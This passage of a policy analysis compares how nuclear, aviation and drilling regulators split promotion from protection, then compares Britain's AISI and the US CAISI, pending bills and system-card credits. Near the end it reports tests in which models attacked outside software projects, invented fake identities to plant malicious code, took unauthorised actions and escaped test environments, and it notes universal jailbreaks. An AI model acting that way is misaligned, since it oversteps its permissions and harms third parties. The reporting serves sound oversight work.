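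The sandboxes would also have to be much bigger, or pool their data. If 10% of rejected companies later caused a serious incident and the sandbox cut that to 5%, researchers would need about 430 accepted and 430 rejected companies for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Spain's 12 systems are far too few, and even the FCA's first five cohorts would be enough to detect only a larger effect.

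A regulator could test whether relaxed rules add anything to advice by giving some companies a full sandbox trial and others only advice. If the companies that received only advice raised as much money and caused no more harm than the others, the regulator could stop granting exemptions and continue to provide advice through case officers.

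## Separating promotion from protection

When one body both promotes an industry and protects the public from it, a government can remove one of those tasks. US lawmakers and officials did this to the regulators of nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling, long enough ago that we can see the results.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 Congress asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to keep its reactors safe. In 1961 the AEC took a modest first step to reduce the conflict between these goals by putting its licensing staff in a separate branch that answered directly to the commissioners. But the safety research budget stayed with the division that developed new reactors. Milton Shaw, who headed that division from the mid-1960s, gave priority to the breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it consumes.

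The arrangement's weakness became public in a dispute over emergency cooling. If a large pipe burst, a reactor's emergency system had to flood the core with water before the fuel melted. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the water never reached the model core. At hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the cooling systems.

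Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The clearest improvement was the NRC's own research office, which meant that regulators no longer depended on the promoters to pay for safety experiments. The NRC was also willing to act, and in March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because of errors in their earthquake calculations.

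Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Many NRC staff had worked for the AEC, so their habits were slower to change after the split than their employer and legal task.

In later decades the main complaint was that the NRC was too cautious. The reactor company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing one design for approval. A regulator whose only task is protection could plausibly become too cautious. But the NRC wasn't solely responsible for the industry's decline. Utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978, largely because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and construction costs rose.

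Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation does not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Fifty years after the split, the nuclear regulator had an innovation mandate again, though a much weaker one than the AEC's. President Trump applied stronger pressure in May 2025 with an order calling for decisions on new reactors within 18 months, and dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson the following month.

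### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar dual mandate from 1958. In May 1996, a plane belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. An internal FAA memo from February had suggested that the airline should have to requalify to fly, but ValuJet kept flying. Critics blamed the FAA's duty to promote aviation.

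That October Congress removed most of the FAA's duty to promote air commerce, though the agency still has a legal duty to encourage civil aviation. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to address a public perception that promoting aviation conflicted with keeping it safe, and that they did not mean to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

By the FAA's count, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But the FAA gives much of the credit to a joint safety team it formed with airlines and manufacturers in the late 1990s. The team analysed past accidents and agreed on ways to prevent similar ones, which required close contact with the industry.

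Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight software relying on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the safety approval work on the FAA's behalf. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had sometimes sided with the company against the agency's own engineers.

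The FAA's dependence on Boeing is a better explanation for the 737 MAX crashes than its duty to promote aviation, which Congress had mostly removed 22 years before the first crash. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the approval work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Weeks before the first crash, Congress had also passed a law pushing the FAA to delegate more of this work. After the second crash, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

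AI testing institutes depend on developers for access, and often for technical explanations too. Rewriting an institute's mission would leave that dependence in place.

### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. It had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started an oil spill that lasted 87 days.

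Within a month the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the break-up of the MMS, without waiting for Congress. By October 2011 three separate bodies were handling leasing, safety and revenue. The government also hired more inspectors and tightened the rules on well design and companies' safety plans. Salazar could have made these improvements without a split. In 2016 Congress's auditors found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

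Carrigan, who studies agencies with several purposes, disputes that the dual mandate caused the failure. The MMS already kept its revenue staff apart from its offshore staff, and a 2008 scandal over officials who took gifts from oil companies involved the revenue side. Carrigan argues that the MMS favoured drilling because politicians and the public wanted cheap domestic oil, and that splitting the agency could not change that. The argument is stronger for revenue than for leasing, because the division that inspected rigs also ran the lease sales.

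### Remedies short of a split

The simplest alternative is to rank the two tasks. Britain's financial regulators already do this, with growth as a secondary objective. But a ranking settles only the easy cases, because estimates of risk leave so much room for judgment.

Separating staff and budgets can help if the split includes the money for finding facts, which the AEC's split did not. The European AI Office could avoid the same mistake by giving its safety unit a protected budget and a head whom the officials in charge of innovation can't overrule. The units could still share what they know about the technology.

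Fixed terms are meant to protect an agency's leaders from ministers. NRC commissioners serve five years, and no more than three of the five can belong to one party, but neither rule prevented Hanson's dismissal. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposes a five-member AI regulator partly modelled on the NRC, but doubts that Congress can still make it independent. The Supreme Court has recently rejected independent agencies in general, with an exception for the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for good cause, though no court would enforce the promise. Parliament faces no such obstacle in Britain, but ministers there eased out the CMA's chair without changing the law.

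A duty to publish may suit a testing institute best. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but can't ground a plane or fine an airline. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and the Transportation Secretary must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days. An AI institute with similar duties could publish a summary of each evaluation after giving the developer time to fix any dangerous flaw. The government would have to reply to the institute's public recommendations but could still reject them.

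### Two British calls for a regulator

In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI regulator distinct from AISI. The committee's concern is the lack of legal powers over developers. Its proposal would separate testing from enforcement rather than promotion from protection, since AISI has no promotional task.

The committee also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. That would move the conflict to ministers, who want AI to spread through the economy. They might set lenient limits, but they would have to do so openly, and the regulator would have a standard to enforce.

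The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked in September for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee wants the law to place responsibility on the companies best able to prevent harm, often the developers, who can currently pass liability on to their customers. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the regulator would be independent and could pull systems off the market, and systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The Bill would also ban some uses of AI, such as inferring people's emotions.

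At present, a developer can release a model while officials are still considering it. Under the committee's plan, a high-risk system would have to wait for prior approval, so a regulator short of staff would delay good products as well as bad ones. The NRC's history suggests that companies would then demand an innovation mandate for the new regulator. Ministers could create one without a new Act by adding the regulator to the list of regulators subject to the growth duty, as they did with Ofcom in 2024.

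Campaigners and think tanks disagree about AISI's place in such a scheme. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator that licenses frontier developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI independent of ministers but keeping it a technical body without regulatory powers. Licensing powers would end AISI's reliance on developers' goodwill, but they would also give developers a reason to tell its scientists no more than the law required.

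Ministers have not committed to a position. In a letter of 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

### Bills in Congress

The main US bill on CAISSI would keep promotion and protection together. The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The 16 June draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have the center measure risks, help companies and government share information, and ensure continued US leadership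 in AI, without giving it any power to regulate.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the center's current allocation but only about a quarter of AISI's budget, based on ABC News's comparison. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered, but withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that kept the committee from exceeding $20 million.

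Lawmakers have discussed moving the center from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State. The study in the bill would assess whether the center should move to another Commerce agency or become one itself, but not whether it should move to another department. It would also recommend how much money and any extra powers the center should have. The bill says the Commerce Secretary "may" conduct the study, so it is optional. Moving the center out of NIST but keeping it within Commerce could make it more prominent, but the Secretary would still be in charge of it. The Department of Energy is not obviously neutral either, because it inherited the AEC's work on developing nuclear power and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

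The bill would make it harder to abolish the center or ignore it. The Secretary would have to report to Congress each year on the center's budget and goals, and the center's director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. But the director would have no fixed term and could choose whether to publish evaluations. If the White House wanted to stop the center's reports again, as it did in June 2026, the law would do little to protect a director who objected. The center would also expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

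The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader US House of Representatives draft from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would combine the two tasks more closely. The center's purposes would include accelerating the "secure innovation and adoption" of AI as well as measuring and reducing national security risks. According to Transformer, the center would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, with $100 million in authorised funding, and would license the private organisations that audit frontier developers. Those developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

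The draft also builds promotion into its definition of adequate safety. Auditors would ask whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $1 billion, so on a simple reading it would pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. An auditor with a purely protective standard might reject any model with that risk, whatever its benefits. Moving the center to another department would not change this test.

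Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it proposed to override state laws, and its sponsors began to promote parts of it separately. One result is the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Obernolte presented it as a way to protect Americans while ensuring that the US "remains the global leader in AI", quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

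| Proposal | Effect on the two tasks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's regulator | Separates enforcement from AISI's testing | Published 18 November 2026; the government normally has two months to reply |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights' AI Bill and regulator | Creates a protective regulator | Published 14 September 2026; reply due by mid-November; ministers have not introduced the Bill |
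| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Keeps both tasks in one center | The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026, the latest action that FYI's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists |
| Great American AI Act | Keeps both tasks and adds the licensing of auditors | A discussion draft of June 2026; its sponsors have turned to separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Adds audits and incident reports | Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 |

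The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Because developers would not choose their own auditors, the auditors would have less reason to please them in the hope of more work. But developers would fund the system through an opt-in fee, so those that disliked strict audits might leave, much as American banks once left strict supervisors.

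### One statute for both tasks

South Korea and Japan have deliberately combined promotion and protection. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, provides support for data centres, training data and AI companies, and also sets safety and transparency duties. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and hiring. Developers of models above a very high computing-power threshold have extra safety duties. The Ministry of Science and ICT both promotes the industry and enforces most of these rules.

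The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer. The ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year. The ministry can also investigate a company and order it to correct a breach, but the fine for ignoring the order is equally small.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, imposes no fines. It created a headquarters led by the prime minister to plan the country's AI policy, and asks companies to cooperate with the government. Officials can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and then offer guidance. When Grok produced sexualised images of real people in early 2026, Japanese officials could ask X to improve its safeguards, whereas Ofcom could open an investigation that might end in a large fine.

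A law that combines promotion with protection can still be strong. The EU's AI Act lists innovation among its purposes and allows fines of hundreds of millions of euros. The Korean and Japanese legislatures chose light penalties because they wanted companies to invest, and they could have made the same choice in a law that dealt only with safety. Japan can also use its existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime, so the AI Promotion Act is not its only protection.

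Combining promotion and protection has one practical advantage. A ministry that pays for a company's computing power could make safety tests a condition of the money, which would give it some influence even without large fines. But it might hesitate to cut off a company if its own reputation depended on that company's success.

### The case against separation

Few people can test a frontier model well, and a second body would compete for them. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the center hire up to 15 critical technical experts outside the normal rules on pay and recruitment. In Britain, a new regulator could recruit from AISI, which would weaken the institute, or ask AISI to run its tests. Asking AISI to run the tests would avoid duplication, but its findings could then lead to penalties, and developers might share less unless the law compelled them.

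Information also moves more slowly between bodies than within one. The US bill would deliberately make this worse by barring any federal, state or local government from using what a developer shares with the center to regulate that developer's related activities. Companies would talk more freely, but a separate regulator might have to rediscover a danger that government scientists already knew about. A better rule would protect trade secrets while letting the center pass on evidence of serious harm.

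A new regulator might be weak. The NRC began with the AEC's licensing staff and files, and with authority over every civilian reactor. An AI regulator would start with none of these, and the companies it supervised would release several generations of models while it was still hiring. If Parliament gave it powers but little money, it would have to accept developers' own evidence about their models, as the FAA accepted Boeing's evidence about its aircraft.

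## Comparing AI oversight before and after the innovation mandates

Britain and the United States founded their testing institutes within days of each other in November 2023, and in 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the names. Only the American institute had "innovation" added to its name and was given promotional tasks. If an innovation mandate changes what a tester does, the American institute should have changed in ways that the British one did not.

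| Measure | AISI to February 2025 | AISI since then | US center to June 2025 | US center since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, bias, persuasion | Bias dropped, criminal misuse added | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", mainly to national security |
| Model access | Voluntary | Voluntary; lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 | Voluntary; OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 | Voluntary; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026 |
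| Findings published | Reports on American models, two of them joint with the US institute | Results on American and Chinese models | Two joint reports with AISI on American models | Mostly reports on Chinese models; officials paused public reports in June 2026 |
| Money and staff | Just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 | More than 100 technical staff; an extra £120 million | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | $10 million a year, plus a loan |
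| Security of leadership | No protection in law | No protection in law; an interim director from September 2025 | No protection in law | No protection in law; one director removed and another resigned in 2026 |
| Influence on releases | Advice only | Advice only; developers have fixed flaws it reported | Advice only | Advice only; Anthropic fixed a flaw it helped to find in 2025, but it had little say over Fable, Mythos or GPT-5.6 |

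The US center's budget hardly moved when its mission changed. The clearest difference is in what the two institutes publish.

### Counting credited findings

Transformer noticed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards from the summer of 2026 credited AISI, but not the US center, with finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI's cards allow a fuller count because they give each outside tester its own section. The table counts those sections in three OpenAI cards: the GPT-5.5 card from April 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from July, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from September.

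| Model | Sections credited to AISI | Sections credited to the US center |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 (hacking, safeguards) | 2 (biology, hacking) |
| GPT-5.6 | 4 (hacking, safeguards, alignment, monitorability) | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 (alignment, monitorability) | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 2 |

Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and monitorability means how easily an observer can catch it when it doesn't.

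AISI's sections report that it found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. CAISI's two short sections describe what GPT-5.5 could do and report no flaws in its safeguards.

The timing is more informative than the totals. In April 2026, ten months after CAISI got "innovation" in its name, it and AISI had two sections each. By July CAISI had none, though its mission had not changed. Between those months, the White House had removed CAISI's director and officials had told it to stop publishing reports on models. Those decisions fit the drop better than the mandate does, although the instruction was about CAISI's own reports and may not have limited what developers could publish.

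CAISI may have done work even where this table shows a zero. Two sources told Transformer that CAISI was still testing frontier models, and OpenAI could not include classified results in a public card.

Counting only the findings credited to an institute by name leaves out others too. Anthropic says "a partner" saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. The partner could have been CAISI, a private company or somebody else. The two institutes have also agreed to share research and testing, so one may have helped with work credited only to the other.

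Three cards from one developer are a small sample, and counting sections does not distinguish a serious flaw from a reassuring result. AISI's total fell from four sections to two between July and September, though its mission did not change. AISI had limited time with GPT-6 Astra and could not finish some of its planned tests.

### Two testers, one model

The best evidence on American bank supervisors came from cases where two of them examined the same bank. The nearest equivalent for AI is GPT-5.5, which both institutes tested for hacking skills. OpenAI gave them the version it planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests.

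CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and a test of finding software flaws, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed the model by hand. AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. It judged that the model might be able to attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it was inside them.

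AISI's more worried tone is weak evidence that CAISI, the American institute, was more lenient. The institutes used different tests and compared GPT-5.5 with different models, and OpenAI wrote both summaries. AISI's margins of error, 13 and 20 percentage points, are wide enough for the two scores to overlap. Even a real difference in tone would not show whether CAISI weighed the risk differently, tested less thoroughly or yielded to pressure.

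### The case that the mandate weakens oversight

The strongest evidence against the mandate is that the US center stopped reporting on American models before the order to stop publishing. In late 2024, under its original name, it published joint reports with AISI on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the year after the renaming, its main public evaluations were of Chinese models.

A need to keep developers happy doesn't explain this well, since AISI depends on the same companies and kept publishing. In May 2026 it reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also published its results on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber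 evaluation*). The American mission remains a plausible cause, because an office meant to defend American technology abroad has little reason to publicize that technology's faults.

However, AISI has an easier task. Britain has no company of its own to rival OpenAI or Anthropic, so both institutes have mostly been frank about foreign products. Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company, is the closest Britain has to a domestic frontier developer. A better test of AISI's candour would be a critical report on a model that British ministers hoped to export.

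The American mission is also narrower. OpenAI credited CAISI only with work on biology and hacking, while some of the most disturbing results on GPT-6 Astra came from AISI's alignment tests. AISI put the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model sometimes attacked outside software projects, in some cases inventing fake identities to get malicious code accepted. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so OpenAI and AISI could not be sure how it would behave in reality.

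A tester that checked only whether AI helped with weapons and hacking might never have run that exercise. But CAISI's mission covers "demonstrable risks", and by the autumn of 2026 AI agents had attacked real systems, so even a cautious official could now count such behaviour as demonstrated.

Critics also worry that an office set up as industry's contact point will become dependent on industry. A tester can be just as dependent without such a role, as AISI's case illustrates. According to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not give AISI the model to test before its launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations got access. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out.

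The refusal followed AISI experiments in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developer's hacking safeguards. Anthropic accepted that its model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside hacking tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The pause may have been a precaution, but other testers could still conclude that they may lose access to the next model if a test goes badly wrong.

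### The survival argument

The best defence of the American mandate is that it may have saved an office that the Trump administration could have closed at will. The office kept its core testing work and signed up three more large developers. In MacKenzie's statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson took its survival as a sign of bipartisan support.

Whether the change was worthwhile depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the renamed office does 70% as much useful protective work as the old institute, and the new name guaranteed its survival. The change was then worthwhile if the institute had less than a 70% chance of surviving under its old name. If that chance was 90%, the change reduced the expected amount of protective work.

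Nobody knows the true figure. Carson's point about bipartisan support can also be used to argue the other side, because if Republicans in Congress valued the testing, the old institute may have been safer than it looked.

Kyle took a middle course, replacing "safety" with "security" in AISI's name without giving the institute a promotional task. A similar name might have satisfied the Trump administration, which has repeatedly given security agencies a larger role in AI. Carvao (2025), writing the day after Lutnick's announcement, saw some contradiction in its promises to uphold national security standards and to free innovators from their limits.

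Any protection the mandate gave was also short-lived. It may have helped the office survive through 2025, but it did not prevent the center from losing its director, web page and public reports in 2026.

The new testing agreements are weak evidence in favour of the mandate, because developers had also signed agreements with the old institute. But if CAISI was among the American organisations that tested Mythos 5.1, it kept access to a model that AISI could not test before launch. That would be an advantage, though it could come from CAISI being American as easily as from it being friendly to industry.

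### Powers, money and independence

Neither of the two institutes has legal powers, so such powers can't explain why they differ. Carson warned in 2025 that lawmakers still had to give CAISI enough "resources and authority", which the change of mission did not provide.

Funding explains more of the difference between the British and American bodies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, and Transformer puts it at little more than a sixth. AISI can afford to study alignment, safeguards and monitorability as well as weapons and hacking, while the US center, with less than a third of AISI's staff, has to choose among these subjects.

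But the funding gap already existed in April, when OpenAI credited each institute with two sections, so it does not explain why CAISI's name disappeared from OpenAI's cards by July. A small budget probably does limit how many subjects CAISI can cover.

Independence is the explanation that fits the evidence least well. Neither institute has legal protection from ministers, and AISI may be closer to its government than the other is. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Transformer links such connections to AISI's greater influence across government, including its work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

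AISI's main advantage over CAISI is political support. British ministers gave AISI more money and pressed for its access to be restored when American officials interrupted it, while the White House removed CAISI's director and gave the institute little part in major decisions. A new minister could withdraw AISI's support.

### Other things that changed

Several other changes make it hard to isolate the mandate's effect, most seriously the change of government in Washington. Lutnick renamed the institute less than five months after Trump took office, so nearly all the evidence on the new mission comes from one administration. Even with its old mission, the institute might have published less about American models under Trump. Britain had the same government before and after the renaming, so AISI's record is easier to interpret.

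The administration's quarrel with Anthropic affected the choice of CAISI's director and possibly CAISI's standing in the White House. The quarrel may also have affected what Anthropic published about CAISI. OpenAI's system cards are better evidence in this respect, because OpenAI had publicly asked for a stronger CAISI and had no obvious reason to hide CAISI's work.

Secrecy grew as models became better at hacking. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classed as "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its risk framework, and its system card contains no hacking scores from either institute, possibly because publishing them would be dangerous. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published AISI's detailed hacking scores for GPT-5.6 but nothing from CAISI. If secrecy explains why CAISI's results were missing, the American government must have applied a stricter rule to its own tests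 than Britain did.

Finally, the models themselves improved quickly. GPT-5.4 never completed AISI's 32-step attack, GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts in April, and GPT-5.6 completed it in seven of ten in July. AISI would have reported more alarming results over those months even if its mission, funding and staff had stayed the same.
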